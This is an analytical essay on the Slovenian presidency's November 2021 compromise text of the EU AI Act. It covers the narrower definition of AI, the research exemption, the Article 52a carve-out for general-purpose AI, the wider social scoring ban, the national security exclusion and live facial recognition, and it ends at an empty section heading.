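# The Slovenian presidency's November 2021 compromise text on the EU AI Act and its critics

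## What the text was and what it changed

The European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, on 21 April 2021. Slovenia chaired the negotiations between governments in the second half of that year and was the first to redraft any of the proposal. On 29 November it sent the other member states its version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Most of the later argument was about two of its changes. It extended a ban on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character, to private companies, and it added Article 52a, under which general-purpose AI systems would not by themselves fall under the law.

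### How an EU law comes about

Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of a law. The European Parliament, whose members are elected by citizens, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then amend the draft. It becomes law only if both adopt the same text. Because the AI Act is a regulation, the adopted text applies directly in every member state, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explained when the proposal came out.

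Governments take turns chairing the Council for six months each. Portugal held this role, known as the presidency, in the first half of 2021, Slovenia in the second, and France from January 2022. The presidency runs the meetings and, when the other governments disagree about a draft, writes a compromise text that it hopes they will accept. The text is not binding, and Parliament has no part in it. The governments whose comments went into it have not voted on it and may reject any line. The next presidency does not have to keep it either, and by February 2022 France had drawn up proposals of its own, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022). The Council has a position only when ministers agree on a "general approach", which the presidency then takes into negotiations with Parliament. For the AI Act, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) gave 6 December 2022 as the date for that step, a year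 after the Slovenian text.

### What the Commission had proposed

The European Commission sorted AI by what people use it for. Its summary page, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Article 5 banned a few practices, such as subliminal manipulation that causes harm and social scoring by public authorities. For limited-risk systems, Article 52 required that people know when they are dealing with a machine and that anyone using AI to make a deepfake disclose it. The proposal added no new duties for minimal-risk systems.

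Most of the draft dealt with high-risk systems. A system counted as high-risk if it was a product (such as a lift, toy or medical device), or a safety component of one, that EU product law already required an outside body to test. It also counted if its use appeared in Annex III, a list of sensitive areas that included school admissions, hiring, credit scores, policing, asylum and the courts. A high-risk system had to meet detailed requirements on data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Before anyone sold it or put it into service, it had to pass a conformity assessment, which checked that it met those requirements.

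The provider carried most of these duties. The Commission defined the provider as the person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, to market it or put it into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. It defined the user as anyone who runs a system under their own authority, except for private purposes. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants is therefore the provider, the employer that runs it is the user, and the applicant is neither. The Dutch government noted this in its written comments and was still examining whether people affected by AI systems had enough legal protection. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) contains these comments and those of 16 other states.

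The classification depends on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same code can therefore fall into different classes. Finland said in its comments that image recognition that picks out members of ethnic minorities should count as high-risk and perhaps be illegal, but that a car can use the same components to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag. Classifying by purpose works well enough for a product with one declared use, but less well for a system that can translate, answer questions and recognise speech for whoever buys access to it. Slovenia wrote Article 52a for systems of this second kind.

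### How Slovenia drafted it

Slovenia described the work in a progress report of 22 November, which has the same title as the compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). A working party of national telecommunications officials had begun work on the proposal under the Portuguese presidency. Under Slovenia it met eight times between 6 July and 16 November, and the Commission went through the entire text with the delegations. There were also five online workshops, and a sixth on 30 September for justice and home affairs, which discussed the definition of AI and live facial recognition by the police.

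Telecoms ministers discussed the proposal by video link for half a day on 15 October, according to the presidency (the Dutch comments give the 14th). They backed a single law for all sectors and asked for more work on its scope, its definitions, the feasibility of the high-risk requirements and the burden on small firms. In written comments, however, Czechia said it still doubted whether one law for all sectors was needed, and Slovakia wanted the Council's lawyers to say whether the EU treaties provided a sufficient legal basis for it.

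In October the presidency also asked for written comments on the first 29 articles, by the 26th. It made the request on 5 October according to its progress report, or 12 October according to the compromise text, so member states had at most three weeks to reply. Slovakia complained that it had time only for remarks, not drafting suggestions, and the Netherlands urged the presidency to put thoroughness before speed. The presidency counted replies from eighteen member states, but the secretariat's two tables list nineteen. The first has seventeen, and the second, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), adds Hungary and Ireland. The Council removed passages from both tables before releasing them, so the record of who asked for what is incomplete.

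Slovenia circulated the compromise text on 29 November and presented it to the working party the next day. The Austrian Parliament's register entry *Artificial Intelligence Act compromise proposal (Articles 1-7 and Annexes I-III)* (2021) lists that session. The Council had marked the text LIMITE, a label that restricts circulation, but Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, published it along with the Council's progress report.

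The compromise text was a partial redraft. The presidency rewrote Articles 1 to 7 and Annexes I to III, made linked changes in a handful of later articles, and left Articles 8 to 22 alone for lack of time. This gap matters because Articles 1 to 7 determine which systems the law covers and which of them are high-risk, while the obligations of high-risk providers start at Article 8. After ministers discussed the work in December, the Slovenian minister Boštjan Koritnik included "requirements for high-risk AI applications" in the subject matter of the proposal, in a statement that appears in IEU Monitoring's *EU-wide cybersecurity rules*. That was generous, since his government had redrafted the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk but had barely touched the requirements.

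### The main changes

The law firm Sidley observed in *EU Council Publishes Changes to Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal* that the overall structure of the Act stayed the same, and so did the fines. Within that structure, these were the main changes:

- The law would not apply to AI that anyone develops or uses exclusively for national security.
- It would not apply to scientific research either, within limits.
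- The definition of an AI system became narrower.
- A developer would become a provider only on marketing a system or putting it into service, whereas in the Commission's draft the aim of doing so was enough.
- Importers, distributors and some product manufacturers joined the list of those to whom the law applies, a gap that Denmark had pointed out.
- The ban on social scoring would cover private companies as well as public authorities.
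- The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which the Commission had limited to age and disability, would extend to their social or economic situation.
- Police would have slightly more grounds for live biometric identification in public places, and others could carry it out on their behalf.
- The high-risk list gained digital infrastructure, pollution control and insurance, and lost crime analytics.
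- General-purpose AI systems would have no "intended purpose" in the legal sense, and so no duties of their own (Article 52a).
- Every 24 months the Commission would have to assess whether the lists of AI techniques and high-risk uses needed amending, and present its findings to Parliament and the Council.

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Vincenzo Tiani of the Brussels Privacy Hub, a university research centre, welcomed the last of these a week later in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* (2021). They took it to mean that the Commission must update the high-risk list every two years, but Article 84 only requires the Commission to assess whether an update is necessary. The Commission had proposed to review the list every year, so the two-year interval looks like a step back, although the duty to present the findings was new.

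### A narrower definition of AI

The Commission's draft defined an AI system as software developed with "one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" that could produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Annex I listed three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation. The third group made the definition very wide, because a great deal of ordinary software does some statistics or looks for an optimum.

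Several governments objected. Ireland told the Council of the EU that it feared the law could capture "ordinary automated processes" with no AI in them. The Netherlands worried that a broad definition, a long list of techniques and broadly drawn high-risk areas could together bring in algorithms that pose hardly any risk to fundamental rights, and could overburden small firms. Sweden made much the same point. Italy agreed in part and wanted the definition tied to "machine learning or self-running algorithms". But its comments (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 3 November 2021) also pointed out that a definition confined to software would miss AI functions that run entirely in hardware, on specialised chips.

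Slovenia replaced the definition of an AI system. Under the new one, a system takes in data and inputs from machines or people, "infers" how to reach goals set by people by learning, reasoning or modelling with techniques from Annex I, and generates outputs that influence its surroundings. The presidency said it wanted to provide legal clarity and exclude "more traditional software systems". It also added the words "generative AI systems", a year before ChatGPT came out, and changed "software" to "system", which happens to meet the Italian point.

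The narrowing comes entirely from the second step, which requires a system to infer how to reach its goal. A payroll program that applies a fixed formula does no such inference, so it would presumably be excluded. A credit score that a bank derives from past loans by ordinary regression is harder to exclude, because regression is a statistical approach in the sense of Annex I, and fitting it to data is surely a kind of modelling. In the Council of the EU's progress report, the presidency claimed to have refined Annex I as well, but the annex it circulated a week later has the same three entries as the Commission's. The presidency did newly require that any techniques the Commission added to the annex fall within the new definition. The text does seem to narrow the definition, but by less than the presidency's description suggests.

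Malgieri and Tiani thought that the new definition and the treatment of general-purpose systems could bring clarity and lighter burdens for developers, but could also leave gaps in protection. The final law keeps the idea of inference from this draft, defining an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, but drops the list of techniques from the definition.

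### The research exclusion

No article in the Commission's draft exempted research, but one sentence in Recital 16 protected research on the manipulative systems that Article 5 would ban, provided that the research did not expose people to harm through use of the system and followed recognised ethical standards. Recitals are part of the preamble, which helps to interpret the articles but creates no duty by itself.

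Governments wanted more than that. Czechia and Belgium proposed near-identical clauses to exclude research from the law entirely, and both asked the presidency to delete the sentence in Recital 16. Sweden wanted an exclusion for legitimate research that follows ethical standards, and warned that Europe would otherwise lose innovation and competitiveness. Portugal was concerned about researchers who upload models to public software repositories, as they routinely do. Under the Commission's wording, they or the people who run the repositories might be regulated.

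Slovenia added two paragraphs to Article 2. Paragraph 6 exempts AI systems built and put into service only for scientific research and development, along with their output. Paragraph 7 exempts research and development on any AI system, as long as it does not lead to placing the system on the market or putting it into service. A model that a university builds only to study language would come under paragraph 6. A company's prototype would come under paragraph 7 until the company released it. A commercial AI tool that a laboratory buys for its experiments gets no exemption. The presidency explained in a new Recital 12a that the law should not undermine research and should respect the freedom of science.

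Malgieri and Tiani objected that testing can itself do damage, citing emotion recognition and systems that sort people by biometric data on pseudoscientific grounds. They would have preferred to give researchers easier access to regulatory sandboxes, where an authority supervises experiments and can relax the rules. They have a point, mostly because paragraph 7 sets no condition about the people on whom a developer tries out an unreleased system. Recital 12a does call for recognised ethical standards, but recitals are not binding. When Slovenia deleted the old sentence from Recital 16, as Czechia and Belgium had asked, it also removed the condition about exposing people to harm. Paragraph 7 does not resolve the Portuguese case either, because supply free of charge can count as placing on the market, and Slovenia did not make clear whether an upload to a repository counts.

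### What the progress report left open

Slovenia ended its report to the Council of the EU with four problems for later discussion. One was the high-risk requirements, which many delegations found vague in places and too strict in others. The Commission wanted training data to be "free of errors and complete", which in most cases is close to impossible. Another was cost, since small companies, unlike large ones, might not be able to absorb the paperwork and fines. A third was the overlap with existing law, above all the General Data Protection Regulation, where governments feared that companies would face conflicting obligations.

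The remaining problem, and the one that matters most for Article 52a, was how to divide duties along the supply chain. Several member states had remarked that nearly all duties fell on the provider, although AI systems often involve many parties and it is not always clear where one firm's part ends. The written comments in the Council of the EU's table give more concrete examples. Finland described public-sector systems as collections of components that several authorities and companies build together and constantly update, which fits badly with a law designed around a single provider. The Netherlands asked what happens when a public body develops a system in-house and then uses it, and so is both provider and user. Belgium asked whether the user, the developer or the supplier must reduce a risk once it appears, and whether they could settle this by contract. It warned that if they could,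 the user might end up with all the responsibility.

In the report, the presidency responded only that it might be worth reconsidering how the law allocates responsibilities. For general-purpose systems, it had already chosen. Under Article 52a, whoever puts such a system to a regulated use would take on the duties, and the company that built it would have none.

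## Should developers of general-purpose AI be exempt? The case for and against

### What Article 52a provided

Under the first paragraph of Article 52a, marketing, supplying or using a general-purpose AI system does not by itself bring the system under the law. Under the second, anyone who uses such a system for a purpose the law regulates, or markets it under their own name for such a purpose, counts as a provider. So does anyone who builds one into a regulated system, with or without modifying it, under the third. The fourth paragraph says these rules apply whether or not the system is open source.

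The Council of the EU text defines these systems only in Recital 70a, which describes them as "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, pattern detection, question answering and translation. This definition is very loose, and its list of functions ends with "etc." When the Council used nearly the same list in December 2022, Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, pointed out that almost every current AI system detects patterns (Muller (2023), in *General Purpose AI*). The seller of a fairly narrow system could therefore try to pass it off as a general one.

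The recital also states that suppliers of general-purpose systems, pre-trained models and data "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies that rely on them, so that those companies can comply. Downstream companies would have preferred to see this in the article, but none of its four paragraphs repeats it, so a start-up could not enforce it against its supplier.

The presidency's cover note is blunter than the article and is probably the better guide to what the presidency wanted. According to the note, marketing or using a general-purpose system "should not trigger any of the requirements". The article has the qualifier "by themselves only", which seems to let the law cover a developer that does something more, such as advertising its model to recruiters. But Slovenia also changed the definition of intended purpose, so that general-purpose systems "shall not be considered as having"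 one. An authority would normally look for a purpose in sales material, among other places, so the new definition leaves little scope for covering such a developer.

### An example: ranking job applicants

If a start-up buys access to a developer's language model and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, the tool is high-risk because Annex III lists AI for "screening or filtering applications". Under the third paragraph of Article 52a, the start-up is the provider, and the developer has no duties.

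The start-up must then show that the data behind the tool are relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, and examine them for bias. Its technical file must describe, where relevant, where the training data came from and how they were selected and labelled. The tool must be accurate enough for its purpose, and the instructions must state its level of accuracy. The start-up must also provide a risk management system, logs and a means of human oversight. For hiring tools, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself and must then keep the file for ten years.

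The start-up can test the tool's accuracy by collecting CVs, asking experienced recruiters to rank them and comparing the results with the tool's. Describing the training data is harder, because the start-up knows what data it used to adapt the model, but only the developer knows what the model was originally trained on. The draft does not make clear how much of this the start-up must find out. Under Annex IV, providers must describe their "recourse to pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties", and perhaps a paragraph naming the model would be enough. However, Article 10 sets standards for the data used to develop a high-risk system, with no exception for data that another company collected. If an authority applied Article 10 to the developer's data and the developer refused to disclose them, the start-up could not comply.

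An employer's personnel department might instead put CVs straight into the language model, without the start-up's tool, and ask for a ranking. The second paragraph covers anyone who "uses" a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose, so the employer becomes the provider and takes on the whole list of duties. If it had bought the start-up's tool, it would have been only a user, who must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. A manager who pastes in forty CVs would probably not realise that the company must now complete a conformity assessment. The drafting is also circular, because the intended purpose depends on what the provider has written about the system, and the employer has written nothing.

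A developer that sells its own CV-ranking product is the provider and has all of a provider's duties. In this case, the company with the duties also has the data. The exemption therefore depends on the product, not the company, and a developer could avoid the high-risk rules by selling only the general model and leaving hiring tools to others.

### The case for the exemption

The AI Act regulates uses of AI. A language model may suggest recipes to one customer and rank job applicants for another, and only the second use can keep someone from getting a job. The Commission seems to have reasoned this way at first. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained Council minutes showing that the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose systems, "as only high-risk use is regulated" (Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*). The law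 scholar Lilian Edwards, a prominent critic of Article 52a, accepts part of this argument. In *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022), she gives the example of facial recognition that a company could sell either to control entry to prisons or to track shoppers for advertising, and says it is impossible to evaluate the risk of such a system in the abstract.

The high-risk requirements are also technically difficult to apply to a system with no stated purpose. Article 8 makes the intended purpose part of the standard for meeting all of them, and Article 9 requires tests against thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose". An error rate that is harmless in a tool for translating menus may be unacceptable in one that sorts applicants, so a developer who has stated no purpose has no threshold to test against. Microsoft argued in an open letter to the Czech presidency in autumn 2022 that without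 a known purpose "there is no way of being able to comply" with the high-risk requirements. Google had told the Commission in July that general-purpose systems are "not themselves high-risk" and that several of the requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

Both companies wrote after the Slovenian text. Google was objecting to the Council of the EU's *French compromise proposal* (2022), which applied many of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that "may be used" in a high-risk way. Microsoft went further than Slovenia and saw no need for a section on these systems. Deleting Article 52a, however, would also remove the paragraphs that make downstream companies responsible.

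The presidency's own reason was to clarify the role of those who contribute to an AI system "without being providers", because the supply chain is complex. Clarity has some value even to a company that dislikes the rule. Under Article 52a, the start-up in the example knows before it signs a contract that it will have to answer to the authorities.

Another argument for the exemption does not depend on anyone's commercial interest. Applying the high-risk requirements to language models might produce costly rules that miss the real dangers, and lawmakers can rarely revise a law quickly. An exemption at least leaves room for rules that suit these models. The risk is that nobody writes those rules. The November 2021 text did not require anyone to do so, although the final law did impose specific duties on providers of general-purpose models.

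### The case against, with the replies

In March 2022, Edwards wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that product safety law puts most duties on manufacturers because they know best how to make their products safe. She welcomed the fact that Article 52a applied to downstream companies even if they had made no "substantial modification" to the system, a condition that might have exempted many of them. But she wrote that such a company "almost certainly lacks" access to the training and test data and cannot compel changes to the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have the data, the models and the resources to test and alter them, would be exempt.

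She illustrated the problem with a longer chain. An academic puts a training algorithm online, a start-up uses it to train a model, a cloud company builds that model into its software, and a government department buys the software for a public service. The system may become high-risk only at the last step, and by then some of the parties have no contract with one another.

Supporters of the exemption could reply that companies can settle these matters by contract. DigitalEurope, an industry association, wanted them to be free to divide responsibilities this way. A developer that hopes to sell to banks and hospitals has good reason to supply the documents they need. Muller, though she opposed the exemption, made a similar point when she predicted that nobody would use a system without proper logging for high-risk purposes. Edwards thought it "highly unlikely" that customers would get such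 rights by contract. Her prediction seems more realistic, since a few large suppliers would have more bargaining power than their many small customers, but nobody had yet tested it under the new law.

ALLAI was more concerned about the effect on small firms. In a March 2022 paper, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), it warned that these firms might find compliance too burdensome or technically impossible. Even if the developer helped, a small company would bear full responsibility for any damage and have no proper means of redress. ALLAI concluded that the exemption could stifle the innovation it was meant to protect, because small firms would avoid general-purpose systems and innovation would become more concentrated among the developers of those systems. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small firms, makes the same complaint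 in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*. Small firms cannot guarantee that a supplier managed risk and quality properly while building its model, so the alliance wants developers to carry "a fair share of the burden".

Not everyone who claimed to represent small firms agreed. In September 2022 BSA, a software industry association that Microsoft founded, urged the EU to reject the rules then under discussion for general-purpose AI. It argued that people use such systems mainly for low-risk tasks and that the duties would be disproportionate. Allied for Startups signed the letter and noted that many European start-ups would have to comply too. Schyns points out that Allied for Startups' sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. That is a reason to treat its signature with caution, but its argument is valid for start-ups that train general models, which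 would gain from the exemption. Start-ups that build on those models would lose, and they are presumably far more common, since training a large model costs so much.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, argued that a single language system can be the basis of several hundred products, so one flaw can affect them all. Its example was the anti-Muslim bias that researchers had found in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could pass into news articles, teaching materials and chatbots. Every high-risk product would still undergo its own check, so the start-up with the CV tool would have to look for bias even if the developer were exempt. But hundreds of companies would then be looking for the same flaw, and none of them could remove it from the underlying model. Products outside the high-risk list would get no such check.

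In May 2022 the institute proposed to replace the exemption with duties for developers. They would have to:

- meet the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full;
- meet the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible";
- assess reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- give safety information and instructions to companies further down the chain;
- check regularly for new risks;
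- register their systems in the EU database.

An outside body would also have to assess each system before it went on the market. The Future of Life Institute had published the same scheme two months earlier in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022). The scheme is stricter in one respect than the Commission's regime for hiring tools, because the start-up could assess its own CV tool but the model's developer could not assess its own model. The institute wanted both the developer and the companies downstream to count as providers at the same time, but its draft makes the developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply". These describe what downstream companies do, so a developer's lawyer would read the clause as releasing the developer from a provider's obligations when a downstream company meets those conditions.

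### Where the two sides part

Commentators disagreed about whether the exemption was new. Open Future, a think tank, described the article as a clarification in *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a note dated the day of the compromise text, despite the note's title. Malgieri and Tiani took the article to exclude all general-purpose systems. Open Future was closer to the truth on high-risk duties, since a developer could already claim, as Edwards herself observed, that it had intended no high-risk use when it supplied its system. The article's changes were narrower. A developer that openly lists hiring among fifty possible uses has a much better defence than before, and an employer who uses the model directly now clearly counts as a provider. The first paragraph also exempts general-purpose systems from "the provisions of this Regulation", not only the high-risk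 rules, so the maker of a general chatbot might argue that it need not even tell people they are talking to a machine.

The second disagreement is about who can comply. The US government sided with the companies in a September 2022 paper to the Czech presidency, calling risk management duties for all general-purpose providers very burdensome and in some cases impossible. Muller went through the requirements one by one and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

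| Requirement | What a developer could do, according to Muller |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Run a continuous process that includes risks to downstream products |
| Data quality | Meet the general standards easily, and those for particular groups of people where it knows the likely use |
| Documentation | Draw it up, as its customers need it |
| Logging | Build it in, which downstream companies cannot do themselves |
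| Transparency | Meet almost all of it, except for describing the oversight measures left to the user |
| Human oversight | Build in technical measures, but not ensure that two people confirm a biometric match |
| Accuracy and robustness | Meet them for reasonably foreseeable uses |

Muller called this assessment preliminary, and she left aside whether anyone can meet the requirements. She also goes too far on logging, because the start-up can record every CV it sends to the model and every score it gets back. Still, her list is a better reply to the companies than a general appeal to fairness. Google and Microsoft have a strong case on requirements that depend on the people and the setting, but a developer can document its own training data without knowing that a customer will rank CVs. This supports dividing the duties, whereas Article 52a left them all with one party. Muller, though, wanted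 the full set to apply to developers whenever high-risk use was reasonably foreseeable. She admitted that general-purpose systems might then always have to meet the high-risk standard, even for harmless tasks. BSA's complaint about disproportionate duties is a strong objection to that proposal.

The last disagreement is about which uses a developer can foresee. The draft defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use that departs from the intended purpose but that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour. Under the Slovenian text, a general-purpose system has no intended purpose to depart from, so the definition hardly applies to it. The Future of Life Institute argued that a system that can spot both skin cancer and potholes has two purposes, and that a general-purpose system has many, along with some that nobody intended. Muller preferred "reasonably foreseeable use", a concept already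 in EU product safety law that covers only the uses a developer can sensibly anticipate.

Hiring is surely such a use, and was in 2021, but other cases are harder. The institute's own evidence includes GPT-3's ability to write simple programs, which surprised its developers. That supports the institute's proposal for regular checks after release, but it also supports Microsoft's doubts about how much a developer can test beforehand. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* finds that the notion of intended purpose still fits systems such as ChatGPT badly under the final Act.

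### Did lobbying produce the article?

Corporate Europe Observatory accuses US technology companies of having "secured regulatory carve-outs for some of their key AI products". The dates do not support counting Article 52a as the first of these. The earliest company statement on general-purpose AI that Schyns quotes is from April 2022, when Google vice-president Marian Croak spoke about the division of responsibility at an event Google sponsored. The Google paper, the BSA letter, the US government's paper and the Microsoft letter all came later. Schyns also writes that the lobbyists took notice when general-purpose AI "entered the lexicon" of the Act, which puts their campaign after the article.

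Her report does record earlier contacts. Microsoft wrote to the Commission on 26 April 2021, days after the proposal, to ask about the balance of regulation and competition with China. In July it discussed the effect on start-ups and small firms with Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department in charge of the Act. On 11 October Facebook told the office of Commissioner Thierry Breton that it was in touch with member states and members of the European Parliament about the law. Schyns quotes nothing from these records about general-purpose AI. Facebook's remark is the most suggestive, because governments were preparing their written comments for Slovenia that month, but it gives no details of what was discussed.

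Better evidence may never appear, because diplomats in the Council do not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists. Schyns asked the French and Czech representations for comment but does not report asking the Slovenian one. The comments that governments sent to the Council before the article existed might show where it came from, but the published record is incomplete. The presidency, which was short of time, could also have written the exemption without any help from lobbyists. If only high-risk use matters, as the Commission first thought, then exempting a system that has no declared use is the obvious next step.

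## Social scoring, policing and national security: what rights groups and scholars said

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, reviewed the Slovenian and French drafts in *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights* (2022). It was more concerned with surveillance, policing and social scoring than with general-purpose systems, which the review does not mention. EDRi thought Slovenia had weakened the Act on surveillance and policing, but had made a change EDRi wanted on social scoring. The rights groups that read the Slovenian text said little about Article 52a, its provision on general-purpose systems.

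### The ban on social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the Commission's draft covered AI systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, used to rate people's trustworthiness "over a certain period of time" from their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It banned such ratings only if they led to bad treatment that was unrelated to the context the data came from, or that was unjustified or out of proportion to what the person had done. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) kept these conditions but no longer limited the ban to public authorities. It also deleted the word "trustworthiness", so that the ban would cover ratings of any personal quality.

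Slovenia also changed Recital 17, which explains the ban on social scoring. The Commission's text had referred to social scoring "for general purpose", meaning an all-round score applied across different areas of a person's life (the phrase is unrelated to general-purpose AI). Slovenia deleted the phrase but added that the ban "should not affect lawful evaluation practices" that serve one or more specific purposes, which preserved the distinction between all-round and specific scoring.

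The presidency hardly explained why it had extended the ban. In the Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2021), it wrote that it did not want to limit "this practice only to the public sector". This restates the change without giving a reason and, taken literally, means that the presidency wanted companies to do social scoring too.

### A bank, an insurer and a landlord

A bank that refuses a loan because the applicant has defaulted before is using financial data for a financial decision. Neither condition for the Article 5 ban on social scoring applies, so the score stays legal, although Annex III makes the scoring system high-risk unless a small provider runs it for its own use. If the bank marks the applicant down because of her friends on social media, the data come from an unrelated context and the ban probably applies. In that case Recital 17 would not exempt the bank,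 because it protects evaluation for a specific purpose, such as deciding on a loan, only if the evaluation is lawful.

Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022), in *Proposed EU AI Act—Presidency compromise text*, called the new sentence in the recital confusing because it seems to refer to social scoring that falls under the Act and is still lawful, yet Article 5 covers only scoring that leads to bad treatment. The sentence is probably best read as reassurance for banks that do ordinary credit scoring. It could influence how a court interprets "unrelated" or "unjustified", but a recital cannot override an article.

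A car insurer that charges more after two accidents is in much the same position as the bank. Setting the premium by the customer's shopping habits is legally riskier, because the first condition depends on whether the contexts are related, even if those habits predict claims well. The second condition fits insurance badly because it compares the treatment with a person's "social behaviour or its gravity", and many premiums depend on age, which is not behaviour.

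The Commission's ban on social scoring did not cover private landlords who rated tenants on their own account. Under the Slovenian text, they could still reject an applicant over unpaid rent, but probably not over political posts or a ten-year-old quarrel with a neighbour. However, Slovenia kept the words "over a certain period of time", so a landlord who ran a single check could argue that the ban did not apply. Annex III's list of high-risk uses also did not mention tenants, so a tenant rating that was not banned would escape the high-risk requirements unless it amounted to a credit score.

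### EDRi's doubt about welfare

EDRi welcomed the extension of the social scoring ban to private actors, which it had called for. It also welcomed the removal of the references to "general purposes" and "trustworthiness", which it found vague and unhelpful. It was less sure that the ban would cover the many algorithmic systems already doing harm, including in social welfare. EDRi had written in *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) that fraud detection systems wrongly targeted poor, working-class and migrant areas.

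The doubt was reasonable, because when a welfare office uses an AI system to search its own benefit records for claimants to investigate, the data and the treatment belong to the same context. Only the second condition can then apply. The office will reply that looking for fraud is justified and is a specific, lawful purpose under Recital 17. A claimant would have to show that the investigation was disproportionate, which is hard without knowing how the system chose her. Annex III did at least classify as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits.

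### People in a weak social or economic position

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour in a harmful way. Slovenia added people's "social or economic situation" to these vulnerabilities and made a system's effect enough for the ban to apply, without proof of an intention to manipulate. Malgieri and Tiani thought that these changes and the wider scoring ban might be a first reaction to critics who had found the Commission too soft on companies that manipulate consumers. Kazim and colleagues expected the addition to help regulators deal with unforeseen forms of manipulation, but warned that "social and economic situation" could be interpreted so broadly that it created considerable legal uncertainty.

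A bigger weakness was that the harm still had to be physical or psychological, so the text's protection of poor people from exploitation did not cover financial loss, the harm they were most likely to suffer. For example, a lender whose system finds people in debt and steers them towards ruinous loans does mainly financial damage, and Recital 16 referred to EU consumer law for that.

The final Act corrects this. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, count financial and economic losses as harm, though the harm must now be "significant". The Act protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" but, according to the guidelines, not people who are vulnerable for other reasons.

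### National security

The Commission's draft already excluded purely military AI. Slovenia also excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for" national security, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state alone. EDRi regarded this as one of a growing number of loopholes and warned of disproportionate surveillance and discrimination by the state. Malgieri and Tiani pointed out that a biometric system built for national security would be exempt even from the bans in Article 5. They feared that its developers would therefore leave out safeguards from the start and that the system would make more mistakes in use.

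Kazim and colleagues considered the national security exclusion perhaps the most significant change in the text. They wrote that EU laws often make exceptions for national security, but that these are usually well defined and limited, for instance to restrictions on particular rights. Slovenia's text exempted national security from the whole Act and left the term undefined. Each government could therefore interpret it for itself, and some might use it to justify mass surveillance of their citizens.

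The presidency could hardly have ignored the treaty, but neither the treaty nor the Slovenian text settled where national security ends and ordinary policing begins. Article 2 exempted systems "developed or used" exclusively for national security, so a camera network that police shared with an intelligence service would stay under the Act. Recital 12 brought a military system back under the Act once someone used it for another purpose, but it had no such sentence for national security. A police force that took over an intelligence service's software could therefore argue that the exemption still applied, because the software had been developed exclusively for national security.

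### Live facial recognition

The Commission proposed to ban the police from identifying people remotely in real time in public places, which they do mainly by facial recognition. It allowed exceptions for searching for victims of crime, preventing certain threats, and finding suspects or perpetrators of serious offences. Slovenia's text added threats to health and critical infrastructure, and also let the police look for convicts. The presidency described the list as "slightly extended" without explaining why.

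Statewatch drew attention to the wider grounds on 29 November, the day the text circulated, and to new wording that covered the use of such systems on behalf of the police. The presidency called that wording a clarification. Its effect is more mixed than Statewatch's account suggests, because the words "or on their behalf" apply to both the ban and the exceptions. The Commission had defined law enforcement as activities carried out by the authorities themselves, so the ban might not have covered a security firm that scanned a railway station for the police. The Slovenian text extended the ban to such firms, but also allowed them to scan the station whenever the police could.

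Slovenia's text set stricter rules for emergency authorisation than the Commission's, although Statewatch also quoted the presidency's remark that it had "extended" the authorisation process, which sounds like another concession to the police. The Commission would have let officers start without permission in an emergency and ask for it during or after the operation. As Malgieri and Tiani noted, Slovenia required officers to ask during the operation and to stop immediately if the judge or independent authority refused.

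EDRi's main objection was that Slovenia had kept the exceptions to the ban on biometric identification and still limited the ban to live identification by or for the police. EDRi wanted a complete ban and thought there was strong public support for one. Under the compromise text, Article 5 would not stop a shop from comparing its customers' faces with a list of suspected thieves, although the shop would have to follow data protection law and its supplier would have to meet the high-risk requirements. Article 5 also would not stop the police from running the previous week's footage through the same software.

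### Changes to the high-risk list

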